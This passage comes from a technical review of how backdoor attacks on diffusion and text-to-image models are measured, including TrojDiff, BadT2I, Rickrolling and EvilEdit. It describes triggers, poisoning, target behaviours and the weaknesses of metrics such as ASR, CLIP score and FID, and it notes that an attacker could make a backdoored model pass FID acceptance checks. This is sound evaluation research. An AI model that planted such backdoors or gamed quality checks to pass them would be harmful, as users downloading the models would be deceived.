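*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) also described its attack as the first on diffusion models. It used two triggers, a Hello Kitty image blended into the noise and a white square in the bottom right corner of the noise. Unlike BadDiffusion, the attack uses a modified sampler for triggered noise, so its success figures do not measure how well it works with a standard sampler.

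Their three targets match the cases that Salem and colleagues had tried on GANs:

- a class inside the training data: horses for CIFAR-10, and for CelebA faces with heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile;
- a class outside the training data: the handwritten digit 8 from MNIST;
- one single image: a picture of Mickey Mouse.

Chen, Song and Li used mean squared error (MSE) to measure how closely outputs matched the Mickey Mouse target image. With the DDPM sampler, the average MSE ranged from about 0.00001 to 0.00027. Even at the highest average, Markov's inequality implies that at most about 0.5% of outputs could have had an MSE of 0.05 or more.

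Many different images can count as correct for the two target classes. Salem and colleagues had evaluated such targets with FID, which does not give a success rate. Chen, Song and Li ran a classifier on 10,000 triggered outputs and defined attack success rate (ASR) as the share it assigned to the target class. For a baseline, they ran the same classifier on real test images of that class. Their results with DDPM were as follows.

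| Training data | Target class | Real images of the class | Hello Kitty trigger | White-square trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Horses | 90.0% | 90.1% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten 8s | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| CelebA | Faces with the three features | 89.6% | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | Handwritten 8s | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The baseline changes the meaning of the figures. An ASR of 90.1% for horses looks as if one triggered output in ten had failed, but the classifier recognised only 90.0% of real horses. Let s be the true share of outputs that show the target, a the share of true target images that the classifier recognises, and b the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the target. Then

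measured ASR = s·a + (1 − s)·b

With a = 90% and b close to 0, the white-square result of 79.3% corresponds to a true share of about 88%. The same calculation gives an impossible 108% for the CelebA faces with the Hello Kitty trigger. The classifier must have recognised the generated faces more easily than real ones, so its accuracy on real photographs does not apply exactly to generated pictures.

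Chen, Song and Li took the high scores to mean that the triggered pictures were closer to the training images than real test images were, but a generator that drew only the most typical faces would also score well. The classifier scores each picture separately, so 10,000 copies of one recognisable horse would get an ASR of 100%. Rawat and colleagues had defined fidelity as matching the whole target distribution, and those copies would fall far short of that. FID, unlike ASR, would penalise their lack of variety.

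When a backdoor's target is a class in the training data, the generator also produces that class without a trigger. One CIFAR-10 image in ten is a horse, so a clean generator should have an ASR of about 9% if the classifier recognises nine horses in ten. Chen, Song and Li measured an ASR of 0% early in the training of one backdoored model. This is below a clean generator's expected rate, which suggests that triggered noise was not yet producing ordinary pictures either.

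### Pictures that almost match

A class label does not reveal flaws that leave the object recognisable, so Chen, Song and Li also reported attack precision, the share of outputs that fall within the range of real images of the target class. When they removed all randomness from the pixels of the white-square trigger, the triggered 8s always had an abnormal grey patch in the corner, though a classifier could easily still have read them as 8s. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered attack precision from 75.3% to 40.1%.

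The same change raised the MSE for the Mickey Mouse target from 0.000015 to 0.0024. This is still lower than every BadDiffusion average at a poison rate of 10%, and it would count as a success under any plausible threshold. But MSE can hide a local flaw because it averages the error over all pixels. If the whole error lay in a square covering 1% of the picture, the MSE inside the square would be 0.24, and its pixels would be off by about half the range from 0 to 1. People would notice a patch like that. Averaging over all outputs can hide a failed output in the same way.

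### How far the difference from classifiers goes

The *TrojDiff* tests bring the measurement of generator backdoors closer to that of classifier backdoors. When the target is a class that an existing classifier can recognise, evaluators can count successful attacks and calculate a success rate with almost the same formula. The wrong label in *BadNets* came from the attacked model and was itself the harm, so nobody could dispute that it had occurred. *TrojDiff* relies on a second model to label the generated images, so two evaluators using different classifiers may count different numbers of successes on the same images.

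How hard it is to measure a backdoor's success therefore depends on the target, not just on the output being an image. If the target is one fixed image, evaluators can compare pixels and need to agree only on a threshold. If it is a familiar class, such as horses, they need a classifier and an estimate of its errors. These models also took no prompt, so a triggered image only had to match the target. Any picture of a horse counted as a complete success, whatever the background. When a user has asked for a particular scene, a label for one object covers only part of the result.

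### Three attacks under one test

The researchers behind these attacks had each chosen their own targets, triggers and poison rates, so their figures do not rank the attacks. Lin and colleagues later ran all three under shared conditions, with a cat as the target and a poison rate of 10%. The February 2025 version of their benchmark, which they published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, gives these average MSEs:

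| Attack | Average MSE | Largest possible share of outputs with an MSE of 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 20% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 30% |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 70% |

The last column follows from Markov's inequality. All three attacks moved the output towards the target, but their results were weaker than those originally reported. BadDiffusion's MSE of 0.02 is more than twice the highest average that Chou and colleagues reported at the same poison rate in their main CIFAR-10 tests, which used the original sampler. TrojDiff's 0.07 is more than 100 times the highest MSE in the main tests by Chen, Song and Li, 0.0006. Differences in the target, the poison rate, the sampler or the pixel scale could each explain part of the gap.

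The averages also don't show which attack succeeds most often. If every TrojDiff output had an MSE of 0.07, all would fall below a success threshold of 0.1. If 10% of the BadDiffusion outputs had an MSE of 0.2 and the rest were exact, only 90% would fall below it. TrojDiff would then have the higher success rate, even though its average MSE would be more than three times as large.

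## Objects and styles as targets in text-to-image models, 2022–2024

Pixel distance can measure whether a backdoor produces a fixed target image, but a target such as "a cat wherever the prompt asks for a dog" has no single correct picture. The attack succeeds fully whether the cat is black or ginger, asleep or running.

When a backdoor's target is an object such as a cat, pixel distance can rank a failed attack above a successful one. Suppose an evaluator chooses one picture of a cat in a field as the reference. A second picture shows a dog in the same field and differs from the reference only in the tenth of the image that the animal covers. If the mean squared error (MSE) within that tenth is 0.06, the MSE over the whole picture is 0.006. A third picture shows another cat on a red sofa and has an MSE of 0.15. The dog picture's MSE is 25 times smaller than the second cat picture's, even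 though it doesn't show a cat.

A program also needs a reference to recognise most styles, such as watercolour. Black and white is an exception, because a program can check whether each pixel has nearly equal red, green and blue values.

### Patches, objects and styles

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, an attack on Stable Diffusion with three types of target. BadT2I changes the denoising network but not the text encoder. One test prompt was "A dog runs across the field", with an invisible character as the trigger.

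| Target | What the attacker wants | Correct output for the triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A set picture in the upper left corner | A dog running across a field, with a small landscape picture in the corner |
| Object replacement | A cat in place of a dog | A cat running across a field |
| Style | The look of a black-and-white photo | A dog running across a field, in black and white |

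In all three cases, the picture should still show what the rest of the prompt describes. Up to 2024, researchers mostly checked only whether the target appeared. The later benchmark by Lin and colleagues added a separate score for the surviving content, called the preservation rate.

The object backdoor also worked for words that were absent from the backdoor training but close in meaning to those used. When Zhai and colleagues wrote "puppy", one such word, in a triggered prompt, the model drew a kitten. Testing only the word "dog" will therefore miss part of the backdoor's effect.

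### Comparing texts instead of pictures

The first measures for such targets did not use pictures. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) put their backdoor in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet. One network turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a picture. A picture and a fitting caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

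The trigger was usually a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. One version of the attack replaced the user's whole prompt with a hidden one, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing", while the other added an attribute to the user's prompt, such as glasses or the style of Van Gogh. Struppek and colleagues argued that an attack success rate could not easily describe this behaviour, which they considered more qualitative. Because they had changed only the text encoder, they could compare embeddings before generating any images, and they did this on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

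Let E be the clean encoder, E* the backdoored one, v a caption, v⊕t the same caption with the trigger, and y the target text. The three measures were:

- Target similarity: the average of cos(E*(v⊕t), E(y)). High values mean that triggered captions land near the target text.
- Clean similarity: the average of cos(E*(v), E(v)). A value of 1 means that ordinary captions keep their old embeddings.
- z-score: the average similarity between pairs of triggered captions, minus the average for the same pairs without the trigger, divided by the variance of the untriggered similarities.

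The z-score applies only to hidden prompts, where every triggered caption should map to the same point. It measures whether the captions cluster, but not whether they cluster around the right target.

Struppek and colleagues also generated 100 pictures per backdoor from triggered MS-COCO captions. They used a separate, clean CLIP model to compare each picture with the target text and calculate a CLIP score, here the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. These are the averages for hidden prompts, including some from deliberately unbalanced versions of the training.

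| Text encoder | z-score | Target similarity | Clean similarity | CLIP score with target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the backdoor objective | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 15.69 |
| Standard attack | 101.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 30.79 |
| Backdoor objective weighted too heavily | −118.71 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 32.09 |
| No objective for ordinary captions | 524.93 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 29.06 |

When the researchers typed the target prompts into a clean model, its pictures scored 30.31. The standard attack's pictures thus matched the hidden prompt about as well as if the user had typed it. The attack's slightly higher score is not evidence that it did better, because it covers only five of the 35 target prompts used for the clean model's score.

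The last two rows show why measuring text embeddings is a poor substitute for measuring pictures. The encoder with the highest z-score and target similarity had a lower CLIP score than the standard attack, while the one with a negative average z-score had the highest CLIP score of the four. The z-score uses ordinary captions as its baseline, and both encoders had badly damaged embeddings for those captions, which probably distorted the score. Target similarity is also what the attacker's training maximises, so a high value mainly confirms that the training worked. Long, elaborate target prompts had lower target similarity than short ones but produced pictures with higher CLIP scores.

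For added attributes, Struppek and colleagues reported target similarity and example pictures, but no CLIP score. They acknowledged that some attributes failed to appear on celebrities, and that parts of the user's prompt sometimes still affected the image when a hidden prompt was meant to replace it. The average similarity and the examples don't show how often either problem occurred.

### A classifier for each target

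Zhai and colleagues went back to measuring a success rate, using a separate image classifier trained for each target. For patches, they trained the classifier to distinguish MS-COCO photographs from copies with the patch pasted in. For object replacement, they trained it on photographs that contained one of the two objects or the other. For styles, they generated pictures from 10,000 captions, with and without the style words, and trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart.

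| Type | Target | Classifier's accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Landscape | over 95% | 97.8% |
| Patch | Line-drawn face | over 95% | 88.5% |
| Patch | Letter M | over 95% | 98.8% |
| Object | Dog to cat | over 90% | 65.8% |
| Object | Motorbike to bicycle | over 90% | 73.0% |
| Style | Black and white photo | over 95% | 75.7% |
| Style | Watercolour | over 95% | 60.1% |
| Style | Oil painting | over 95% | 64.9% |

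They concluded that the model was more vulnerable to patches than to changes of object or style. Errors by the classifiers are unlikely to account for the whole difference. Suppose the object classifier recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures. An ASR of 65.8% then corresponds to a true share of

(0.658 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 70%

The same calculation gives 79% for bicycles, still well below the result for the patches. As with *TrojDiff*, a classifier's accuracy on photographs may not hold for generated pictures. The style classifier was trained on Stable Diffusion's own pictures, so its measured accuracy is a better guide. A classifier with only dog and cat classes also labels a failed picture, such as one of an empty field, as one or the other.

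Pixel distance still works for patches if it is measured only in the corner where the patch belongs. Zhai and colleagues computed this regional MSE on pictures from 1,000 captions. After 10,000 further training steps on clean data, it was 0.068, which they took as a sign that the backdoor had survived. Like other average MSEs, this figure doesn't show whether some pictures lacked the patch entirely. The classifier would have counted those pictures.

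They also computed two CLIP scores for each triggered picture in the object and style attacks, one with the target text and one with the user's original text. A successful attack should raise the first and lower the second. As a reference for the first score, they scored pictures that a clean model generated when prompted directly with the target text. This reference replaces the fixed target picture as the standard for judging an output.

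### An existing classifier

In *EvilEdit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoided training a new classifier by choosing a target that a standard one could already recognise. They directly edited the weights of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers so that the words "beautiful cat" would produce a zebra. Zebras are one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat" and counted those that an ImageNet classifier labelled as zebras.

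They scored earlier attacks in the same way. Personalization, one of these, ties the trigger to a few pictures of a particular object.

| Attack | ASR | CLIP score with target text |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0% | 9.98 |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 21.01 |
| Personalization | 69.8% | 21.60 |
| Rickrolling | 98.4% | 29.85 |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 31.11 |

The formula in *EvilEdit* compares the picture with the triggered prompt, but the reported scores make sense only if the picture was compared with the target text. A clean model's picture of a beautiful cat would score far higher than 9.98 against its own prompt, since the clean model scored 26.33 on ordinary prompts.

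With no failures in 1,000 pictures, the true failure rate for this prompt is probably below 0.3%. But all 1,000 pictures came from one prompt template, with only the noise changing. The template contains only the object to be replaced, so the test does not measure whether a triggered request for "a beautiful cat asleep on a piano" would keep the piano. Wang and colleagues showed successful examples from longer prompts but did not include them in their success rate.

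BadT2I's 47.5% success rate is well below the 65.8% and 73.0% that the original paper reported for object replacement. The evaluations used different target animals, versions of Stable Diffusion and classifiers. With a classifier that only distinguishes cats from dogs, an image that falls between two animals has a fair chance of counting as a cat. With a 1,000-category classifier, an image counts as a zebra only if that category scores higher than the 999 others. Success rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same attack.

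The choice of classifier also restricted the choice of target. Wang and colleagues used a zebra as the target wherever they needed a success rate, and normally used a gun elsewhere. When they tested several backdoors in one model, the targets were a llama, a flamingo, a lemon, a zebra and a banana. With all five in place, the attack success rate was 99.5%. These targets are distinctive and easy to recognise, so the result is weak evidence about subtler replacements.

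### How CLIP detects a target

CLIP needs no fixed list of categories, because an evaluator can describe the target in words. To decide whether a triggered picture shows a cat or the dog that the user asked for, the evaluator takes four steps:

1. Compute the embedding of the picture with CLIP's image network.
2. Compute the embedding of the target text, "a photo of a cat", with its text network.
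3. Do the same for the original text, "a photo of a dog".
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the picture and each text, and choose the text with the higher value.

The two cosines are usually close together. CLIP multiplies them by a scale factor, normally 100, before turning them into probabilities. If c_target and c_original are the two cosines, then

P(target) = exp(100 · c_target) / [exp(100 · c_target) + exp(100 · c_original)]

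In an invented example, a picture has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.23 with "a photo of a dog". The scaled values are 27 and 23, so

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^−4) = 98%

If the cosines were 0.27 and 0.26, the result would be only 73%.

The 98% depends only on the difference between the two cosines and assumes that the picture shows either a cat or a dog, so it is not the chance that the picture really shows a cat. A picture of a bowl of soup with cosines of 0.14 for the cat text and 0.10 for the dog text would also be classified as a cat with 98% probability. If the evaluator adds "a photo of soup" as a third text and its cosine is 0.28, the probability of a cat falls below one in a million. The reliability of CLIP's classification therefore depends on the list of alternatives, which should include the ways in which an attack is likely to fail.

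### Why a raw score has no pass mark

Results from a newer model show why no single CLIP score with the target text works as the threshold for a successful attack. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) attacked Stable Diffusion 3, which uses three text encoders. They used four types of target: a hidden prompt, an object, a style and an action, such as a person holding an animal instead of pointing at it. They judged objects and styles with specially trained classifiers, and hidden prompts and actions with a model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. The table gives their results when they attacked all three encoders.

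| Target | ASR | CLIP score with target text, attacked model | CLIP score with target text, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | 97.8% | 29.77 | 30.61 |
| Object | 100% | 26.93 | 26.77 |
| Style | 100% | 20.68 | 19.85 |
| Action | 76% | 23.19 | 23.18 |

The clean model's scores are so high that they almost certainly come from pictures of the target text itself. Even for such pictures, the score depended heavily on the type of target. With a pass mark of 25, a typical style picture would fail, even though the style classifier accepted every one. With a pass mark of 15, the style pictures would pass, but so would a typical unrelated picture from the tests by Struppek and colleagues, where the average score without a backdoor was 15.69.

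CLIP scores from different papers don't share a scale. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 26.33 for a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ordinary prompts, while Chen, Jeong and colleagues reported 15.20, which is lower than the average for unrelated pictures in *Rickrolling the Artist*. Both used the same model, so the gap must come from the prompts, the version of CLIP or the way the researchers computed the score. A CLIP score is informative only next to reference values from the same set-up, ideally one for a clean model prompted for the target and one for a clean model given the original prompt.

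### Subtracting the rate without the trigger

A success rate needs a reference too. Some captions already ask for a black-and-white photograph, and every detector makes some mistakes, so part of the outputs will count as successes without any help from the backdoor. Let r₁ be the share of triggered pictures in which the detector finds the target, and r₀ the share for the same prompts and noise without the trigger. The effect of the trigger is

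r₁ − r₀

Suppose a detector classifies 76% of triggered outputs and 6% of untriggered ones as black-and-white. The trigger raised the rate by 70 percentage points. Without it, 94 of every 100 pictures would have been in colour. If the trigger never turned a black-and-white picture into a colour one, it changed 70 of those 94, or about 74%. Dividing by 94 excludes pictures that would have had the target style anyway, just as the condition y ≠ t in a classifier's attack success rate (ASR) excludes inputs that already belong to the target class.

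The correction matters more for some targets than for others. For patches, r₀ is close to zero, because ordinary pictures almost never have a particular landscape pasted into the upper left corner. It is probably higher for styles, and higher still for common objects that often appear in the background. Zhai and colleagues gave no success rate for a clean model or for untriggered prompts, so their style figures of 60% to 76% include an unknown contribution from the captions and the classifier. Wang and colleagues reported a rate of 0% for clean models, as did Chen, Jeong and colleagues.

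Giving the trigger to a clean model shows whether the trigger changes pictures by itself. Struppek and colleagues built on an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character can bias the pictures of a model that nobody has tampered with. Running a backdoored model without its trigger shows whether the target leaks into ordinary outputs, as it did with some of the caption triggers that Chou and colleagues tried.

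A backdoor may leak only on prompts that resemble its trigger. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" to trigger a patch, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words, and they had to change the training to stop it. Wang and colleagues found that, without a similar precaution, "beautiful" or "cat" alone could set off a backdoor meant for "beautiful cat". A random sample of captions would contain few such prompts, so an evaluator has to add them deliberately. Otherwise, r₀ could be close to zero even for a backdoor that leaks.

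### Where CLIP makes mistakes

CLIP condenses a whole picture into one embedding. It tends to register which things are present better than how many there are or how they relate to each other. This causes several kinds of error when it serves as a detector:

- **Several objects.** If the backdoor adds a cat but leaves the dog, both texts fit and P(cat) may be near 50%. The attacker wanted a replacement and would call this a failure.
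- **Counts.** A picture of one cat may score almost as high with "two cats" as a correct picture does.
- **Similar categories.** CLIP separates a zebra from a cat more easily than one breed of dog from another. Everyday language can add to the confusion: in the attack that turned motorbikes into bicycles, the target word was "bike", which many captions also use for a motorbike.
- **Style and content.** If the target text is the user's caption plus "black and white photo", a colour picture already matches most of the words.

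The results for actions in Stable Diffusion 3 fit this pattern. Nearly a quarter of the triggered pictures failed the yes-or-no question, but the average CLIP score was within 0.01 of the clean model's. One explanation is that CLIP hardly distinguishes a person holding a dog from a person pointing at one. Another is that the clean model also often failed to draw the action when asked, which would lower the reference score. Knowing how often the clean model succeeded on the target text would help to separate these explanations, but Chen, Jeong and colleagues did not report it.

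Their style results on another model, Stable Diffusion XL, show a clearer conflict between ASR and CLIP score. Two attacks reached an ASR of 100% according to the style classifier, but their CLIP scores were 17.8 and 16.66, compared with 19.6 for the clean model. The target text describes both the scene and the style, so the attacks may have imposed the style but damaged the scene, which the classifier would miss because it detects only style. The scores may also be low because CLIP recognizes these styles poorly.

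CLIP scores tracked attack success much better when the target was a common object. On the same model, four object attacks succeeded 6%, 46%, 98% and 100% of the time, and their CLIP scores were 18.06, 20.81, 23.73 and 24.94. If every success has one typical score and every failure another, the first two results imply a score of about 24.5 for an attack that always works, which is close to the scores of the last two attacks. The fit was looser in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where the same calculation from the scores for the clean model and EvilEdit predicts 24.7 for Personalization, but the actual score was 21.60. Some of Personalization's zebra images may have been odd enough to match the text poorly while still being classified as zebras.

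### When the attacked model also uses CLIP

Many of these studies use versions of CLIP both to guide the generator and to evaluate its pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from one version of CLIP, and Struppek and colleagues scored its pictures with a smaller version. Chen, Jeong and colleagues attacked a model with three text encoders, two of them from the CLIP family, then evaluated objects and styles with a classifier built from CLIP.

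A generator and the model used to score its images may fail to make the same distinctions. If CLIP gives "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" nearly the same embedding, a generator that relies on CLIP may draw either scene for either text, and CLIP will score both as matches, so the attack gets a high score for pictures that a person would reject. Backdoor training makes this worse when it pulls triggered prompts towards the target in CLIP's own text space, because the attack is then optimising something close to the measure used to evaluate it.

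*EvilEdit* used an independent detector, an ImageNet classifier trained on category labels instead of captions. The classifier detected zebras in 98.4% of the pictures from the Rickrolling attack, which also had a high CLIP score. The overlap between generator and evaluator evidently did little harm for a distinctive animal in a simple prompt. It could matter more for styles and for relations between objects, where CLIP scores are less reliable.

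Using the suspect model's own text encoder to help judge its pictures would be a more serious mistake. A backdoored encoder gives the triggered prompt "a boat on a lake" almost the same embedding as "a photo of Rick Astley dancing". An evaluator who used that encoder to check whether a picture of the singer matched the user's prompt would get a high match score. Struppek and colleagues avoided this by scoring pictures with a clean copy of CLIP, and anyone testing a downloaded model needs to get one from a separate source.

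## FID and other measures of a model's ordinary output, 2020–2026

An attack success rate covers only triggered inputs, and clean accuracy has no direct equivalent for image generators. Researchers therefore used FID, a 2017 measure designed for GANs, to check whether a backdoor had harmed a generator's ordinary output. Salem and colleagues reported FID for their backdoored GANs in 2020, and Lin and colleagues later listed seven papers on diffusion-model attacks that also reported it.

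### How FID works

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, describe the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Feed every image in both sets to Inception-v3, a classifier that learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.
2. Record the 2,048 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, just before it chooses a category. These numbers are the image's features.
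3. For each set, calculate the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which gives the spread of each feature and how the features vary together.
4. Treat each set as a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and calculate the Fréchet distance between the two distributions.

If μ is a mean, Σ a covariance matrix, and r and g stand for real and generated, then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

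Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The part before the plus sign grows when the average features differ, and the rest grows when their spreads or correlations differ. With only one feature, the formula becomes

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the single feature follows a standard normal distribution in a clean model, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A backdoored model behaves in the same way, except that the target leaks into ordinary output and 0.1% of the pictures jump to a point 10 units away. The mean moves to 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the FID. The variance becomes

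0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10² − 0.01² = 1.0989

The standard deviation is therefore about 1.048, and the change in spread adds 0.048² = 0.0023. The total FID is 0.0024, the same as if every picture had shifted by a harmless 0.05 units. Yet a user who generated 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of seeing the target at least once. A leak of 1% would be easier to detect because it gives an FID of about 0.18.

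Many backdoors are never activated when FID is measured on ordinary output. Ordinary sampling practically never produces noise with a grey box in it, and ordinary test captions don't contain a Cyrillic "o". If the trigger never appears among the inputs, FID can only reflect side effects of the training or editing that installed the backdoor.

### A test the attacker wants to pass

In the scenario that Chou and colleagues describe, a user downloads a diffusion model, calculates its FID against the data the publisher claims to have trained it on, and accepts the model if the score is at least as good as the advertised one. A good FID therefore helps the attacker get the model installed.

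Chou and colleagues calculated FID in their own CIFAR-10 tests by comparing 10,000 untriggered images from each model with the 50,000 training images. The table gives the lowest and highest FID across the five targets.

| Poison rate | FID, grey-box trigger | FID, stop-sign trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 14.83 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 8.22–9.92 | 8.09–8.83 |
| 10% | 8.41–10.98 | 7.42–7.83 |
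| 30% | 8.19–14.78 | 7.46–8.08 |
| 50% | 8.42–20.10 | 7.68–8.14 |
| 90% | 12.25–55.42 | 7.22–7.98 |

At poison rates up to 30%, every backdoored model had a better FID than the clean one, so a user choosing by FID would have picked a backdoored model. The backdoored models also did better on the CelebA-HQ faces, scoring between 7.25 and 7.51 against the clean model's 8.43.

The improvement in ordinary pictures is more likely to come from extra training than from the backdoor. Chou and colleagues added the backdoor by training a published model for another 50 passes through the data, while the clean model in the table got no further training. Their intermediate results fit this explanation. With the grey box as the trigger, the hat as the target and a poison rate of 5%, the FID was 16.85 after 10 passes, worse than the clean model's, then fell steadily to 8.65 after 50. The models they trained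 from scratch did not improve on the published model. Two of these had FIDs of about 18 at a poison rate of 5%, and their scores worsened as the rate rose.

The stop-sign results fit less well. Even with 90% of the training images poisoned, the FID was about half that of the published model.

As a control, Chou and colleagues trained the clean model for 50 more passes on clean data. They reported an FID of about 28.59 and called it better than the published model's score. The published model scored 14.83, and lower is better, so either the number or the description must be wrong. If the number is right, extra training on clean data made the model much worse and cannot explain the poisoned models' improvement. If the description is right, extra training may account for much of that improvement. The cause is therefore unresolved, and the low FIDs are not evidence that poisoning improves a model.

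### Sample size and image processing

Sampling error raises FID above its ideal value of zero even when both sets are real photographs from the same collection. Hao Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared CIFAR-10 features with other CIFAR-10 features and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. FID relies on a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries, which a small sample estimates badly. Jayasumana and colleagues note that the size of the error also depends on the model, so using the same number of images for every model doesn't fix the problem. Changing the sample size can reverse the ranking of two models.

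FID also depends on how the software prepares the images. Inception takes images of a fixed size, so the software has to resize them. *MMoT* (2023) lists resizing, rounding of pixel values and file format as choices that affect FID, and names resizing and compression as especially influential. The clean-fid library standardises these steps, but its results are not comparable with those from older programs.

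### Different pictures with the same FID

FID uses only means and covariances, which describe a distribution completely if it is normal but not otherwise. In one dimension, a standard normal distribution and a fair coin toss that gives −1 or +1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID between them is zero, even though the coin toss never produces a value near 0.

Jayasumana and colleagues ran three statistical tests on the Inception features of 30,000 MS-COCO photographs, and all three rejected a normal distribution with near certainty. They argued that this was to be expected because the network learned to separate 1,000 categories, so its features should form clusters. To show the effect of falsely assuming normality, they took a normal distribution in two dimensions, split it into four clusters and moved these further apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The calculated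 Fréchet distance stayed at zero throughout.

Chen started with random noise and adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 other real photographs. An ordinary backdoor attack would not produce such images by accident, but the experiment shows that an attacker who trained a model to pass the FID test could get a good score without good pictures.

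FID relies on dated features from Inception, which was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, most with one prominent object. But text-to-image models generate crowded scenes, paintings and imaginary creatures. According to *BRICS* (2023), FID can improve substantially without the pictures getting better if a distortion happens to suit the ImageNet categories.

In a test with human raters, the version of a model that the raters preferred had the worse FID. Jayasumana and colleagues used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture in steps, and compared the full version with one they stopped early. Three people judged each pair of pictures, for 1,633 prompts. They preferred the full version in 92.5% of cases and the early-stopped version in 6.9%, but the full version had an FID of 21.40, against 18.42 for the other.

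### CMMD and later proposals

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement, CMMD, which changes both the features and the distance. It takes its features from CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Changing the features alone would not have been enough, because CLIP's features also failed the tests for a normal distribution. CMMD therefore replaces the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions:

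MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are the features of two real images, y and y′ those of two generated ones, and E is an average over pairs. The function k measures how similar two images are, from 1 for identical features down towards 0:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

If the two sets follow the same distribution, a real image is on average as similar to a generated one as images within each set are to each other, and the result is zero. Jayasumana and colleagues set σ to 10 and multiplied the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. CMMD matched the human raters' preference on Muse, with a score of 0.721 for the full version and 0.951 for the shortened one, where lower is better. It also rose steadily as the researchers increased the distortion in a set of images, while FID at first improved.

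These are better measurements of picture quality, but CMMD is no better at finding a rare leak. If a share ε of a model's pictures change, the MMD² between the old and new output is ε² times the MMD² between the ordinary and the leaked pictures. The latter cannot exceed 2, so a leak of 0.1% gives a CMMD of at most

1,000 × 2 × 0.001² = 0.002

The gap between the two versions of Muse was more than 100 times as large.

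Researchers have so far mostly used CMMD alongside FID rather than in place of it. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on faster image generation, reports both and calls FID "ubiquitously used". *M3-Score* (2026) finds that FID is still the most frequently reported measure for synthetic medical images, and notes that CLIP was trained on natural images, which limits CMMD in that field. Lin and colleagues used FID but not CMMD in their backdoor benchmark.

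Chen's own proposal, ZID, combines six statistics and tests whether a difference could be due to chance. It pools the two sets of images, shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times, and counts how often a random division scores as high as the true one. None of 499 random divisions did so for the noise images, compared with about a third for the held-out real photographs. Unlike FID, ZID can also indicate whether a model's pictures have become less or more varied than real ones.

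An evaluator could use such a test to check whether a small difference in FID, like the percent or two between Salem and colleagues' backdoored and clean GANs, exceeded sampling error. But harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's output, so the test would react to that as well. The only evidence for ZID so far comes from its inventor's experiments, none of which involved a backdoor.

### Why FIDs from different papers don't compare

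In the original tests of BadDiffusion with the grey box trigger and a poison rate of 10%, the FID was between 8.41 and 10.98. Lin and colleagues ran the attack with a grey box at the same rate and got 18.21. They used a cat as the target, which none of the original CIFAR-10 tests did. This may have raised the FID, but the software, the number of images, the reference set and the length of training also affect it.

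The choice of sampler also affects FID. For one clean model, Chou and colleagues measured an FID of 14.83 with the original sampler and 16.3, 13.0 and 13.1 with three fast ones. These gaps are larger than many of the differences that attack papers cite as evidence of little or no harm.

Even FIDs in the same table may not be comparable. Lin and colleagues report an FID of 13.50 for VillanDiffusion and 28.81 for its text-to-image version, and conclude that the second loses a lot of quality. However, the first model generates small CIFAR-10 pictures and the second generates faces from captions, so the two scores were measured against different sets of real images. An FID for the clean version of each model would show how much the backdoor had reduced quality, but their main results don't include one.

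### Comparing the same prompt before and after

FID compares sets of images, not individual pairs. A more direct method is to give a clean model and its backdoored copy the same prompt and starting noise, then compare the two results. Rawat and colleagues did this pixel by pixel for GANs, using a measure called Expected Distortion. For text-to-image models, Lin and colleagues used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes both images through a neural network, subtracts their features at each position in several layers, and combines the squared differences into one number. Despite its name, LPIPS measures distance, so identical pictures score 0.

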